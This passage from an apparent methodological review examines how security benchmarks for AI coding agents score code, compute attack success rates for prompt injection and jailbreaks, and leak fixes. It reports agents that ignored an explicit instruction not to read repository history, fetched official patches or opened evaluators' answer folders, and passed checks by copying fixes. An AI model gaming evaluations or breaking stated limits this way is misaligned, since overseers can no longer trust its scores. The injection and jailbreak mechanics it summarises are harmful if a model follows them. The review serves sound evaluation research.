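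The oracle also changed which method looked best. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of choosing the extra code that a model sees, once using static analysis and once using exploits. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so about 17 of the 78 pairs of methods were in opposite order. The methods that ranked higher under static analysis included one that supplies general security advice from outside the project, while those that ranked higher under exploits included one that traces an attacker's input through the program. Yu and colleagues conclude that static analysis gives better scores to code that merely contains defensive patterns. This fits the OpenEMR case, in which code written with general advice often checked for the wrong permission, but they did not test the explanation separately.

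### Security tests that a comment could satisfy

Benchmark builders like to reuse the security regression tests that came with a fix, because the tests already exist and were written by people who know the project. But those developers wrote them to protect one particular fix, so the tests can be unreliable for judging code that someone else wrote from scratch.

Wu and colleagues examined the tests in several public benchmarks and found that they check very different things. One Django test in SusVibes checks whether the code calls a particular defensive function, so a program with the same protection in another form could fail. A test in the SALLM benchmark tries to make a program delete a protected file, then checks for the right error message but not whether the file still exists, so a program that prints the message and deletes the file would pass. By contrast, a path-traversal test in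 the CWEval benchmark creates real files, runs the program and checks what it returns. These single examples are not enough to rank the benchmarks.

The worst cases came from CVE-Factory, the collection where Wu and colleagues got their public vulnerabilities. Many of its security tests did not check whether an attack worked. Some searched the source file for a keyword or the text of an error message, others checked that a package name appeared in a list, and some did not load the project at all. One set of tests looked for certain text in the page the server sent, and adding one comment line was enough to pass them. An agent could have left the vulnerability in place and still earned a perfect security score.

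Wu and colleagues wrote new functional and security tests for all 226 vulnerabilities they had selected. The tests access the program as an attacker would, for example through its command line or network address, and record its behavior. The functional tests use the same route, so an agent that blocks the attack by disabling the feature fails them. A test that cannot run counts as a failure. For 215 of the 226 vulnerabilities, the tests gave the right results on both the vulnerable and the fixed code.

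Qwen3.8-Max helped write these tests and was also one of the six models in the benchmark. It ranked in the middle, which gives no sign that it benefited but doesn't rule out a small advantage.

Even tests that observe behaviour cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, divided the tests for 31 small Python tasks by type of attack and kept one part hidden. When models saw only the written requirement, 12 of the 213 programs that passed all the visible tests failed a hidden one (5.6%). When the prompt also contained the visible tests, 73 of 389 such programs did (18.8%). One function for checking web addresses handled every visible example but accepted addresses that disguised their destination in other ways. The models seem to have written code partly to fit the examples, so a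 security score is less reliable when the agent has seen the tests.

### Checking the oracle before using it

Benchmark builders can find many of these faults by running the oracle on code whose correct verdict they already know. Yu and colleagues did this with four versions of the code for each of their 145 tasks.

| Version of the code | Correct result | What a wrong result would reveal | Tasks with the correct result |
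|---|---|---|---|
| The original vulnerable code | Functional tests pass, exploit succeeds | The exploit does not work, or the functional tests demand the defence | 145 |
| The developers' fixed code | Functional tests pass, exploit fails | The fix is incomplete, or the exploit does not depend on the flaw | 145 |
| A secure version by someone who had not seen the fix | Functional tests pass, exploit fails | The tests accept only the developers' solution | 143 |
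| Code that rejects every request | Functional tests fail | Useless code can count as secure | 145, after stronger tests for six tasks |

A security test can be unreliable even if a benchmark has checked it against both the vulnerable and the fixed code. For example, a test might search the source for the name of the function that the fix added. The vulnerable code fails this test and the fixed code passes, as they should. But vulnerable code that mentions the function in a comment also passes, and a safe program that solves the problem differently fails. Running the test on an independently written secure version can expose the second fault.

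To find security tests that check a program's text rather than its behaviour, Wu and colleagues added a control in which they pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments. The comments didn't change the program's behaviour, so they dropped any task whose security test passed this version.

*PoCo* describes two ways in which results on the fixed code can also mislead. If the developers' fix is incomplete, a valid exploit may still work on the fixed code and look faulty. *P2Patch*'s attacks on official fixes show that this happens. The fix may also block an exploit by coincidence, by changing a step that the attack needs on the way to the flaw. The exploit then seems to detect the vulnerability although it never reached it. A manual review of *PoCo*'s own results found neither problem.

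The most useful check of the functional tests was running them on the code that rejects every request. In six tasks this code initially passed, so a program that did nothing useful would have counted as both working and secure. Yu and colleagues added tests until it failed in every task. They also repeated the runs to make sure that the verdicts stayed the same, and had to repair the start-up scripts of three tasks. The independent reviewer asked for a second round of changes in 38 tasks, and nine of these needed a third.

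Some tasks have no historical vulnerable version. For tasks that lacked suitable tests, Liang and colleagues created a vulnerable version by altering a secure program so that it still worked but failed at least one security test. They ran both programs three times, and three doctoral students reviewed each case.

All of these checks use a handful of known programs, but the oracle will later classify thousands of new ones that may be vulnerable in unfamiliar ways. Yu and colleagues therefore also had people try to exploit some of the models' programs by hand. The oracle's result matched the manual result in 95.7% of cases.

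### Human and model judges

A human judge can recognise a flaw that no rule or exploit covers, and most studies measure other methods against expert opinion. For example, someone reviewing a repair can work out what caused the vulnerability and decide whether the new code removes that cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* calls this judgement usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities that need attention.

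Experts can still overlook things, so careful studies report how often two experts agree. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a second reviewer independently labelled 108 of the 1,080 programs. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In CASE-Bench, the kappa between static analysis and exploits was only 0.25. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program, so a program they called secure may contain a different one.

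Language models can read far more code than people can. However, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* notes that a model judge does not observe the running program, and that its verdict can vary widely with the prompt and the surrounding material. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found verdicts also depend on the choice of model, the task format and the prompt wording. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that plausible-looking code can mislead a model. It also warns against using models from one family to write code and to judge it, since they may share blind spots. Saha and colleagues avoided that problem in their main experiments by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge code from seven models by other developers.

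Model judges do better when they have a known answer to compare against. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether a reported flaw matched a recorded vulnerability. Two doctoral students who had not seen the model's verdicts labelled 50 reports, and the model agreed with them on 48. In the other two, it had rejected a correct match. The team then checked every match the model had accepted in the study and found one mistake. This is good evidence that a model can match reports to records, but deciding whether unfamiliar code is safe is harder because there is no record to compare it with.

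### What 50 or 100 checked verdicts can establish

Saha and colleagues checked their judges on two small samples. In the first, several of the authors labelled 100 outputs from all three workspace settings and disagreed with the model judge on three, all from the empty workspace. The judge labelled two of these harmful when the authors could not tell, and the reverse was true of the third. In the second, they checked 50 verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes.

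Steinberg and Gal reran 100 successful exploits from MOSAIC-Bench, each on a fresh copy of the application, and confirmed by hand that all 100 had achieved the attack's aim.

An oracle can still make errors even if a sample of its verdicts contains none. If its error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen verdicts is (1 − *e*)^100. This chance falls below 5% once *e* exceeds about 3%, so a perfect result on 100 verdicts makes an error rate above 3% unlikely. The same calculation gives a limit for error-free samples of other sizes.

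| Verdicts checked | Sample | Errors found | Error rate that the sample makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC-Bench: exploit succeeded | 100 | 0 | Above 3% |
| JAWS-Bench: output is harmful or a refusal | 100 | 3 | Above 8% |
| JAWS-Bench: program runs | 50 | 0 | Above 6% |
| Code auditing: report matches a known flaw | 50 | 2 | Above 12% |

These limits are valid only if the sample was drawn at random from all the verdicts, and MOSAIC-Bench's was not. Steinberg and Gal took 20 cases from each of the five most common weakness classes. Those classes cover 80 of the 199 sequences, and the audit included no cases from the other 26 classes.

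They also checked only successful exploits, for which errors are least likely. The audit therefore does not measure how often applications that the oracle marked secure were actually exploitable. Steinberg and Gal argue that such misses are limited because every exploit works against a reference version of its application. But an agent might build the same flawed feature with a different field name or response format, and the exploit could fail for that reason alone. The published success rates of 53% to 86% may therefore be too low.

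The JAWS-Bench sample covers three settings and several models, so it has too few cases of each to show whether the judge was less accurate for one of them. If it was, part of the difference between two models' scores could come from the judge. The judge's agreement with the authors also shows only that it applied their definition of harm. A person following the same criteria might also have counted what GPT-4.1 called an educational simulation as a successful attack.

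Larger audits take a lot of work because someone has to examine each case by hand. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, a study would have to check about 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes. It would need to do this separately for code the oracle labels vulnerable and code it labels secure.

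## How verdicts become an attack success rate

Even a study whose every verdict is right has to decide what to count and what to divide by. In CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of code gaps taken from past vulnerabilities, models that saw only the file with the gap wrote secure, working code in 12.6% of attempts. In another 44.3% the code worked but the exploit succeeded, and in the remaining 43.1% it did not work. The same verdicts support several headlines:

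- 12.6% of attempts produced secure, working code.
- 87.4% of attempts did not.
- 44.3% of attempts produced a working feature that an attacker could exploit.
- 77.9% of the working code was exploitable (44.3 out of 56.9).

All of these rates are correct. The 77.9% is the relevant one for a developer who has just received code that passes its tests, because failed attempts no longer matter. A manager estimating how many exploitable features a hundred requests would produce needs the 44.3%.

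The choice can also reverse a comparison, as it does for two of the methods the team tested for selecting extra code to show the model. All figures are percentages.

| Extra code shown to the model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works but is exploitable | Exploitable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions that the file imports | 52.1 | 11.8 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Results from a mixture of search methods | 65.1 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 77.1 |

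The imported definitions look ten points safer than the mixture of searches when counting exploitable attempts, but the mixture is three points better when counting secure attempts. The last column shows almost no difference between them, because the imported definitions reduced the amount of exploitable code only by reducing the amount of working code.

### Attempts that never reach the attack

Agents sometimes leave an application that won't start, so nobody can run the exploit. Steinberg and Gal report attack success rates for MOSAIC-Bench both with and without these broken builds.

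| Agent | ASR without broken builds (%) | ASR with broken builds as failed attacks (%) | Exploitable | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4 | 65.8 | 131 | 55 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.1 | 68.7 | 136 | 58 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Flash is the more vulnerable of the two models in one column and the less vulnerable in the other. Kimi K2.6's results add up to 198 sequences, not 199, so the full denominators also differ slightly. With fewer than 200 attempts each, chance alone could move either rate by six or seven points, so both rankings are weak evidence of which model is more vulnerable.

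Counting broken builds as failed attacks shows how often the person writing the tickets gets a vulnerable application. Leaving them out shows how risky the running applications are, but the rate can be misleadingly low or high for an agent that rarely finishes. An agent that broke 190 of 199 builds and left the other nine exploitable would score 4.5% with broken builds included and 100% without them. The number of broken builds should therefore be reported with the rate.

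### Reach times compliance

Day and colleagues combine their two steps, reaching the planted file and complying with it, in a product:

ASR = R × C

R (reach) is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the planted file, and C (compliance) is the share of those sessions in which the attack then succeeded.

The product matters because agents with the same ASR can need different defences. Suppose one agent opens the poisoned file in 40% of sessions and obeys the instruction in half of those, while another opens it in every session and obeys in 20%, so both have an ASR of 20%. If an attacker moves the instruction into a rules file that the harness loads automatically, R rises to 100%. The first agent's ASR then rises to 50% if its compliance stays the same, while the second agent's does not change. Restricting which files the agent reads would help the first agent most, while requiring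 approval for commands would reduce compliance and help both.

Whether an agent reaches the malicious text can also depend on how long it works. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the text in the output of later and later tool calls. With each step later, the agent finished before reaching the text in three or four more of the 20 scenarios.

The formula assumes that an attack cannot succeed unless the agent opens the file, which is true of planted instructions but not of planted code. In the test runs of *Beyond the Payload* without extra instructions, R was 72.3% and C was 51.3%. Their product is 37.1%, but the measured ASR was 44.7%. The agent had run some of the planted code without opening it, so the formula needs a second term:

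ASR = R × C + (1 − R) × U

U is the success rate among runs in which the agent did not open the file, about 27% for test runs and 50% for installations. The second term contributes 7.6 points to the ASR for test runs and 6.8 points to the 29.6% ASR for installations. A model that distrusted everything it read would still lose secrets in these attacks, where it never opened the file, unless it also read more.

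Reach and compliance from separate experiments should not be multiplied. Compliance is measured only on runs that reached the file, and those runs may differ from the rest. When Day and colleagues placed the instruction four folders deep, both reach and compliance fell.

### Ten runs instead of one

An attacker who poisons a public project gets more than one try, since each developer who downloads it and gives an agent a task is another attempt. In *Beyond the Payload*, the planted code leaked a secret in 8.6% of the runs in which GPT-5.4 in Codex fixed a bug. If every run is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* runs is

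1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For *p* = 0.086 and *K* = 10, this gives 1 − 0.914^10, or 59%.

But 8.6% is an average over 20 projects, and projects may differ greatly. Fixing a bug might always involve running the poisoned test file in one project and never in another. The table shows the percentage of projects in which the attack has succeeded at least once, for four hypothetical sets of projects that all average 8.6% per run.

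| How the risk is spread | 1 run per project | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project falls in 8.6% of runs | 8.6 | 59.3 | over 99.9 |
| Half the projects fall in 17.2% of runs, the rest never | 8.6 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
| A fifth of the projects fall in 43% of runs, the rest never | 8.6 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 8.6% of the projects always fall, the rest never | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

With this average, the rate after ten runs can be at most 59% if repeated runs on the same project are independent. The rate is lower when the risk is concentrated in fewer projects, because more of the successes are then on projects that had already been attacked successfully.

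*Beyond the Payload* cannot show which row is closest because the researchers ran each combination of project, planted code, wording and extra instructions only once, to cover more situations. The average is still enough to estimate how many developers would lose a secret, whatever the spread. If 1,000 developers, divided evenly among the projects, each asked the agent to fix a bug, about 86 would lose a secret, and this number is the same in all four rows.

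Tests that repeat attacks have found that some cases are harder to attack than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, guidance published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes tests of whether planted text could take over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would succeed practically every time. Instead, about a fifth of the cases seem to have resisted all 25. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* found a similar pattern in a small test. In five of its 20 scenarios, attacks failed at all five positions tested for the malicious text, and most of those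 scenarios required the agent to take a destructive or highly privileged action.

Agents are also inconsistent when nobody attacks them. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary banking work, a model completed 8 of 25 tasks in all eight attempts, 12 in only some attempts, and 5 in none.

A study that runs each target *n* times can estimate the effect of repetition without assuming that all targets are alike. If *x* of the *n* runs on a target succeeded, the chance that *K* runs picked from those *n* include at least one success is

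1 − C(*n* − *x*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The study then averages the results over all targets. For one success in ten runs and *K* = 5, the result is 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The better estimate still requires the runs on each target to be independent and to use the same configuration, a condition that *Bank-World* states for its own repeated-run scores. It also cannot go beyond the number of runs that the study made.

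### Comparing one try with many

Two rates may both be called ASR even though one allows a single try per request and the other allows hundreds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the second had one try. If each try had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 tries would have a 98% chance of getting at least one. The paper compares this to judging one medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and another by its three-year rate.

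Repeating a request unchanged can be a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another experiment, raising the randomness increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, while the average success rate per response stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings. More requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, which barely changes the average but makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

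Changing the number of responses an attack is allowed can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the small open model Vicuna-7B. An attack that rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, spread over five parallel searches. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 32% with one response. When the researchers allowed both up to five responses, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack's searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

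Repeating a request also raises the chance that the oracle wrongly records a success. If a judge marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, it has a 63% chance of marking at least one out of 100 harmless responses to the same request. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack. A check that looked only for refusal phrases marked at least one response as a success for every request, a model judge did so for half of the requests, and an informal manual review did so for about 42%.

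Pooling results from several agents raises the attack success rate, as repeating an attempt does. In MOSAIC-Bench, 95% of the ticket sequences led to an exploitable application with at least one of four agents, while individual agents' rates ranged from 53% to 86%. The 95% overstates the danger to a company that uses only one agent, because an attacker would face that agent's rate.

### Attackers who adapt

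An adaptive attacker changes an attack after each failure or designs it against a particular model or defence, rather than repeating the same attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random subset of the simulated office tasks, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Testing on held-back tasks shows whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it.

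*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents, rather than coding agents, and gave an attacker up to 64 attempts per task to adapt the malicious text. The table gives results for four of the agents on 1,024 tasks. The last column, calculated from the first, is the attack success rate that 64 independent tries of the original text would give if all tasks were equally vulnerable. All figures are percentages.

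| Model | Original text, one try | Adapted text, up to 64 tries | Original text, 64 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 85 |

GPT-5.5 was the safest of these models against the original text, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the safest against an attacker who could adapt it. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the adapted attacks succeeded far more often than repetition alone could, so changing the text must have helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded less often than the rate calculated for plain repetition, which suggests that every attempt failed on many tasks. We cannot tell from these figures whether adapting the text helped against that model. To find out, the researchers would have had to send the original text 64 times as well. Nguyen and colleagues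 recommend this kind of baseline, which gives the unchanged request the same number of tries as the attack.

A defence also needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it. Day and colleagues tested their rules file against one fixed wording of the attack. A test with a fixed set of attacks measures protection against people who don't know about the defence or don't try to get around it.

No test can cover every attacker, so an adaptive rate also depends on how hard the attackers tried. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, including coding agents. They succeeded at least once against all 13 models. Poor attempts lower the success rate per attempt in such a contest, but they don't change that result.

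### Intervals and clusters of tasks

A published attack success rate comes from a limited number of runs, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved it. *Beyond the Payload* reports a rate of 8.6% from about 480 runs, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 11.5%. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they came from only 20 projects, with 24 bug-fixing runs in each. If runs in the same project tend to turn out alike, they provide less information than 480 runs in different projects would.

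Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when runs in the same project are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always have the same result. With *m* runs per project, *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, which is only an illustration, the 480 runs would be worth about 86, and the interval would widen to roughly 4% to 16%. The comparison between requests is more secure than any single rate, because the same 20 projects appear under every request.

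Yu and colleagues allowed for such clustering with a bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws 51 projects at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate each time. Six of the 51 projects in CASE-Bench supply 67 of its 145 tasks, so a model that handles those six badly will score badly overall. The bootstrap interval for the 12.6% rate was 9.3% to 16.2%. If the 2,610 attempts had been independent, the interval would have been about 11.3% to 13.9%. An interval as wide as the bootstrap's would come from about 360 independent attempts.

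They also checked whether the large projects drove their conclusions. One method, which traces an attacker's input through the program, raised the share of secure code by 5.5 points. The increase was 4.9 points when every project had equal weight and 5.2 points without the six largest projects. The study would usually have detected differences of 5.6 points or more, so smaller differences reported as not significant could still be real.

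Day and colleagues' intervals for the ASR in simple and in complex projects are more than eight points apart. But they treat the 811 sessions in the two groups as independent, although the whole experiment covered only 100 projects. Complexity is a property of a project, so repeated sessions on the same project are not independent evidence of its effect. Intervals that treated the project as the unit would be wider. The team did compare projects when analyzing the separate parts of the complexity score, and the link with configuration files remained.

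The right interval also depends on what the rate is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from its performance on all questions of that kind. An estimate for all questions of that kind needs a wider interval, because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. In NIST's tests, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on questions of that kind in general.

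A study with *T* tasks and *n* runs of each can reduce the uncertainty about tasks in general in two ways. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the average rate is

(variance between tasks) / *T* + (variance between runs of the same task) / (*T* × *n*)

Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. A study that runs ten tasks a thousand times each will therefore measure the success rate on those ten tasks precisely but provide little evidence about other tasks.

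### Tasks chosen because something went wrong

A confidence interval does not correct for how a study chose its tasks. Yu and colleagues started with 1,236 recorded vulnerabilities. They excluded any whose fix changed more than ten files and applied other criteria, which left 488, and then selected 236 that looked reproducible and varied. They dropped 41 of these because the old version failed to build, 30 because the exploit failed to work and 21 because the flaw did not fit into a single gap, leaving 144. They did not look at models' results when choosing, so they did not pick tasks because models fail them, but every task comes from a place where a human developer had made a mistake.

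This makes it impossible to compare agents with human developers on such a benchmark. Suppose a project has 1,000 places that need a security check, and its developers left the check out of 20. A benchmark built from the project's vulnerabilities contains only those 20. The developers' failure rate is 2% in the project but 100% on the benchmark. An agent that fails on 15 of the 20 therefore looks better than the developers, but its record across the project depends on the 980 places that the benchmark leaves out:

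- If it fails on 0.2% of them, it leaves 17 flaws in the project, fewer than the developers.
- If it fails on 1%, it leaves 25, slightly more.
- If it fails on 10%, it leaves 113.

All three agents would score 75% vulnerable on the benchmark. This score does not estimate how often an agent's everyday code is vulnerable, since most everyday code contains no such trap.

A fair comparison would give programmers the same descriptions, with no mention of security, and run the same tests on their code. A reviewer wrote secure versions for 143 of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks, which shows that the tasks are solvable. That result is not a fair human baseline, because the reviewer was trying to write secure code.

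MOSAIC-Bench filters its attack sequences more heavily. Steinberg and Gal dropped sequences whose exploits were unreliable, so flaws that are hard to exploit are missing. A panel of reviewing models also helped decide which sequences stayed, which probably raised the share of vulnerable changes that reviewers with ordinary instructions approved (24.8%). Three of the nine tested models had also helped design the sequences. Those three ended with an exploitable application less often than the other six (60.1% against 69.9%), so their involvement gave the attacks no visible advantage, but three models are too few to settle the question.

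Selection can also affect reach. Day and colleagues used projects of 1 to 5 megabytes so that an agent could explore each in one session. In a much larger project, an agent would probably open a smaller share of the files, so an instruction in an ordinary source file might go unread more often.

ASR depends as much on the mix of attacks as on the mix of projects. CAISI's average of 57% covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious script, so the agency advises publishing the rate for each task as well. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, and 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. Some test sets also include harmless requests, which raise a model's ASR when it answers them, even though it has done nothing wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues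 examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from one study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, only one clearly broke the provider's rules.

### What a reported ASR must state

Readers can interpret an ASR, or compare it with another, only if the study also states:

- what event counts as a success, and which oracle decides
- the raw counts, including refusals, broken builds and runs in which the agent never met the attack
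- whether the rate is per attempt or per target with at least one success, with the number of attempts and the rule for stopping
- the model, harness, version, permissions and date
- what the attacker could change, whether the attacker knew the defence, and how an unchanged attack did with the same number of tries
- how the researchers chose the tasks, and what they rejected
- the results for each kind of attack, and an interval that allows for tasks from the same project

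## Leaked fixes and remembered code in benchmarks

Using a joint pass rate to measure an agent's skill assumes that the agent worked out the code itself. Most benchmarks described so far rebuild a vulnerability that developers have already fixed, so the secure version is public. An agent that finds or remembers that version can pass every hidden security test without considering how an attacker might exploit the code.

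The fix can reach an agent through the project's change history, a copy of the package installed on the test machine, GitHub, or the model's training data.

### Looking up an earlier fix

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code on past bugs in open-source projects. One test used bluemonday, a Go package that strips dangerous code out of web pages, and they deliberately left the project's full history in the workspace. The bug report mentioned that the problem had come up before, as issue 56.

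The agent searched the history for that number and found a commit with the same change that the developers had used to fix the current bug. It followed that commit almost line for line, and its code passed both the exploit test and the developers' own test. In its final message, it mentioned "the fix pattern used before".

When a bug returns, any competent developer would start by reading the earlier fix, as the agent did, and nobody had told the agent not to. Le and colleagues therefore blame the benchmark, which included the answer and then scored the agent as if it had worked it out. The commit here seems to be older than the bug, so a developer at the time could have used it too. A benchmark has a worse fault if its repository history continues past the bug, because the history then contains a fix that nobody had written when the bug was open.

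In two other runs, the agent got the fix in different ways. With Claude Code's default settings, which include web access, the agent's first four actions on a bug in the Go package xz were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official patch. In a PHP task, the harness gave the agent access to a folder where the evaluators kept the correct fix. The agent opened it, and its edits were identical to the official ones.

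Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Six of them keep the full history, including the fix, and none blocks internet access at the network level. One of the six is ARVO, which SecureVibeBench and SecRepoBench draw from. These two benchmarks may not leak fixes, though, because their builders may have cleaned the projects themselves.

### Endor Labs' corrected scores

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs its own leaderboard of coding agents on the SusVibes tasks. It has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, but its correction is based on logged commands that anyone with the logs could check. Compagna (2026) reports in *Agent Security League* that when the company moved from older models to Claude Opus 4.6, the joint pass rate in SWE-agent jumped to 64.0%, compared with a best result of 12.5% in the original study.

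The history of the task folders still contained the complete code. The prompt told agents not to look there, but many did. In one task, three commands recovered all four missing functions.

Endor Labs flagged runs on three grounds: commands that read the history or fetched patches from the web, a close textual match with the official fix, and success on a test that only the official wording could satisfy. The third applied to 21 tasks with badly designed tests, such as one that requires a particular error message. A secure solution with a different message fails such a test, so passing suggests that the agent copied the fix. A language model then reviewed each flagged run, and the company rejected the runs the model confirmed.

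The table shows four agents on 200 tasks each. Column I is the published joint rate before the correction, and column II is the rate with the confirmed runs counted as failures. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes those runs.

| Agent | I (%) | Runs confirmed as copying | II (%) | Joint rate in the other runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent | 64.0 | 163 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
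| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 48.0 | 142 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| GLM-5 in OpenHands | 40.5 | 93 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 36.5 | 99 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

The true inflation in the first row was probably closer to eightfold than to the 42-fold Compagna reports, which is 64 divided by 1.5. The 1.5% treats every copied solution as one the agent could not have written securely by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote secure code in three of the 37 remaining runs, or 8.1%, and scored 8.4% in Claude Code after Endor Labs tightened the prompt. The 8.1% is only a rough guide because the remaining runs are few and may differ in difficulty from the rest.

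In *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), the company suggests that agents that ignore an explicit limit in a test may also do so in production. That concern is reasonable here because these agents had a written rule, unlike the agent working on bluemonday. But it is a separate problem from insecure code, and a joint pass rate cannot measure it.

### Remembered fixes

Cleaning the workspace does nothing about what the model learned in training. Endor Labs reported after testing a later group of models that recall from training had become the main form of copying it could confirm. In November 2026, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the company removed 63 of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the official fix. (SecPass here is the joint rate.)

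That correction makes the functional rate hard to interpret. Two months earlier, Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, had reported 87.2% functional and 37.4% joint for Claude Fable 5.1. The new rates fit 116 working and 66 secure solutions out of 179 tasks, so the removed solutions probably count as failures, and the drop in the functional rate to 64.8% need not mean that the model writes working code less often. Roughly half of the tasks that remained ended in secure code.

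Recall is also harder to prove than a search of the history, which leaves a command in the log. A reviewer usually has to infer recall from the model's reasoning or from a close match with the official code, but two programmers can independently write the same three-line check. Not all memory is a flaw in the test. A model that learned from many projects to resolve a path before checking it can apply that to a project it has never seen, whereas remembering one project's patch helps only with that project.

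### Remembered flaws

Memory can also lower a security score, because a model may have seen the vulnerable version of the code and copy it. Security experts who audited failed runs from the Last Secure Code Benchmark found such copying in GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5. Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes "optimized" a strict check into a lenient one.

GPT-5.6-Sol's failure in the libheif task fits this pattern. Its function was structured like the original vulnerable one. The other five models received the same description, and each wrote the missing check in its own way. GLM-5.3 also guarded against circular references.

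The experts examined only failures, and a remembered fix would have produced a success, so the audit cannot show whether memory does more harm than good overall. The vulnerable version may be common in training data, since it could have been public for years and copied into other projects before anyone repaired it.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, from ETH Zurich, checked whether agents retrieved leaked fixes or recalled code from memory in its C and C++ experiment, which had 200 runs per agent. The figures are percentages of runs. Only GLM-5.3's reasoning was readable.

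| Model | Tried to fetch the original code | Mentioned recalling it in messages | Mentioned recalling it in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 50.0 | 0 | Not readable |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.5 | 0 | Not readable |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Not readable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | Not readable |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 64.0 |

Every attempt to fetch the code failed because the containers had no network access. GLM-5.3 mentioned recall in almost two thirds of its reasoning traces but never in its messages, so the zeros for the other models are weak evidence about what they remembered.

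The 64% figure comes from labels by two language models, which also counted uncertain and unsuccessful attempts to remember code. The researchers did not check whether the recalled code was correct, because they could not tell which version a model was recalling. The experiment's main finding is more reliable than the absolute rates, because each agent could have remembered the same code when working on the secure and insecure versions of a project.

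### Removing the history and the spare copies

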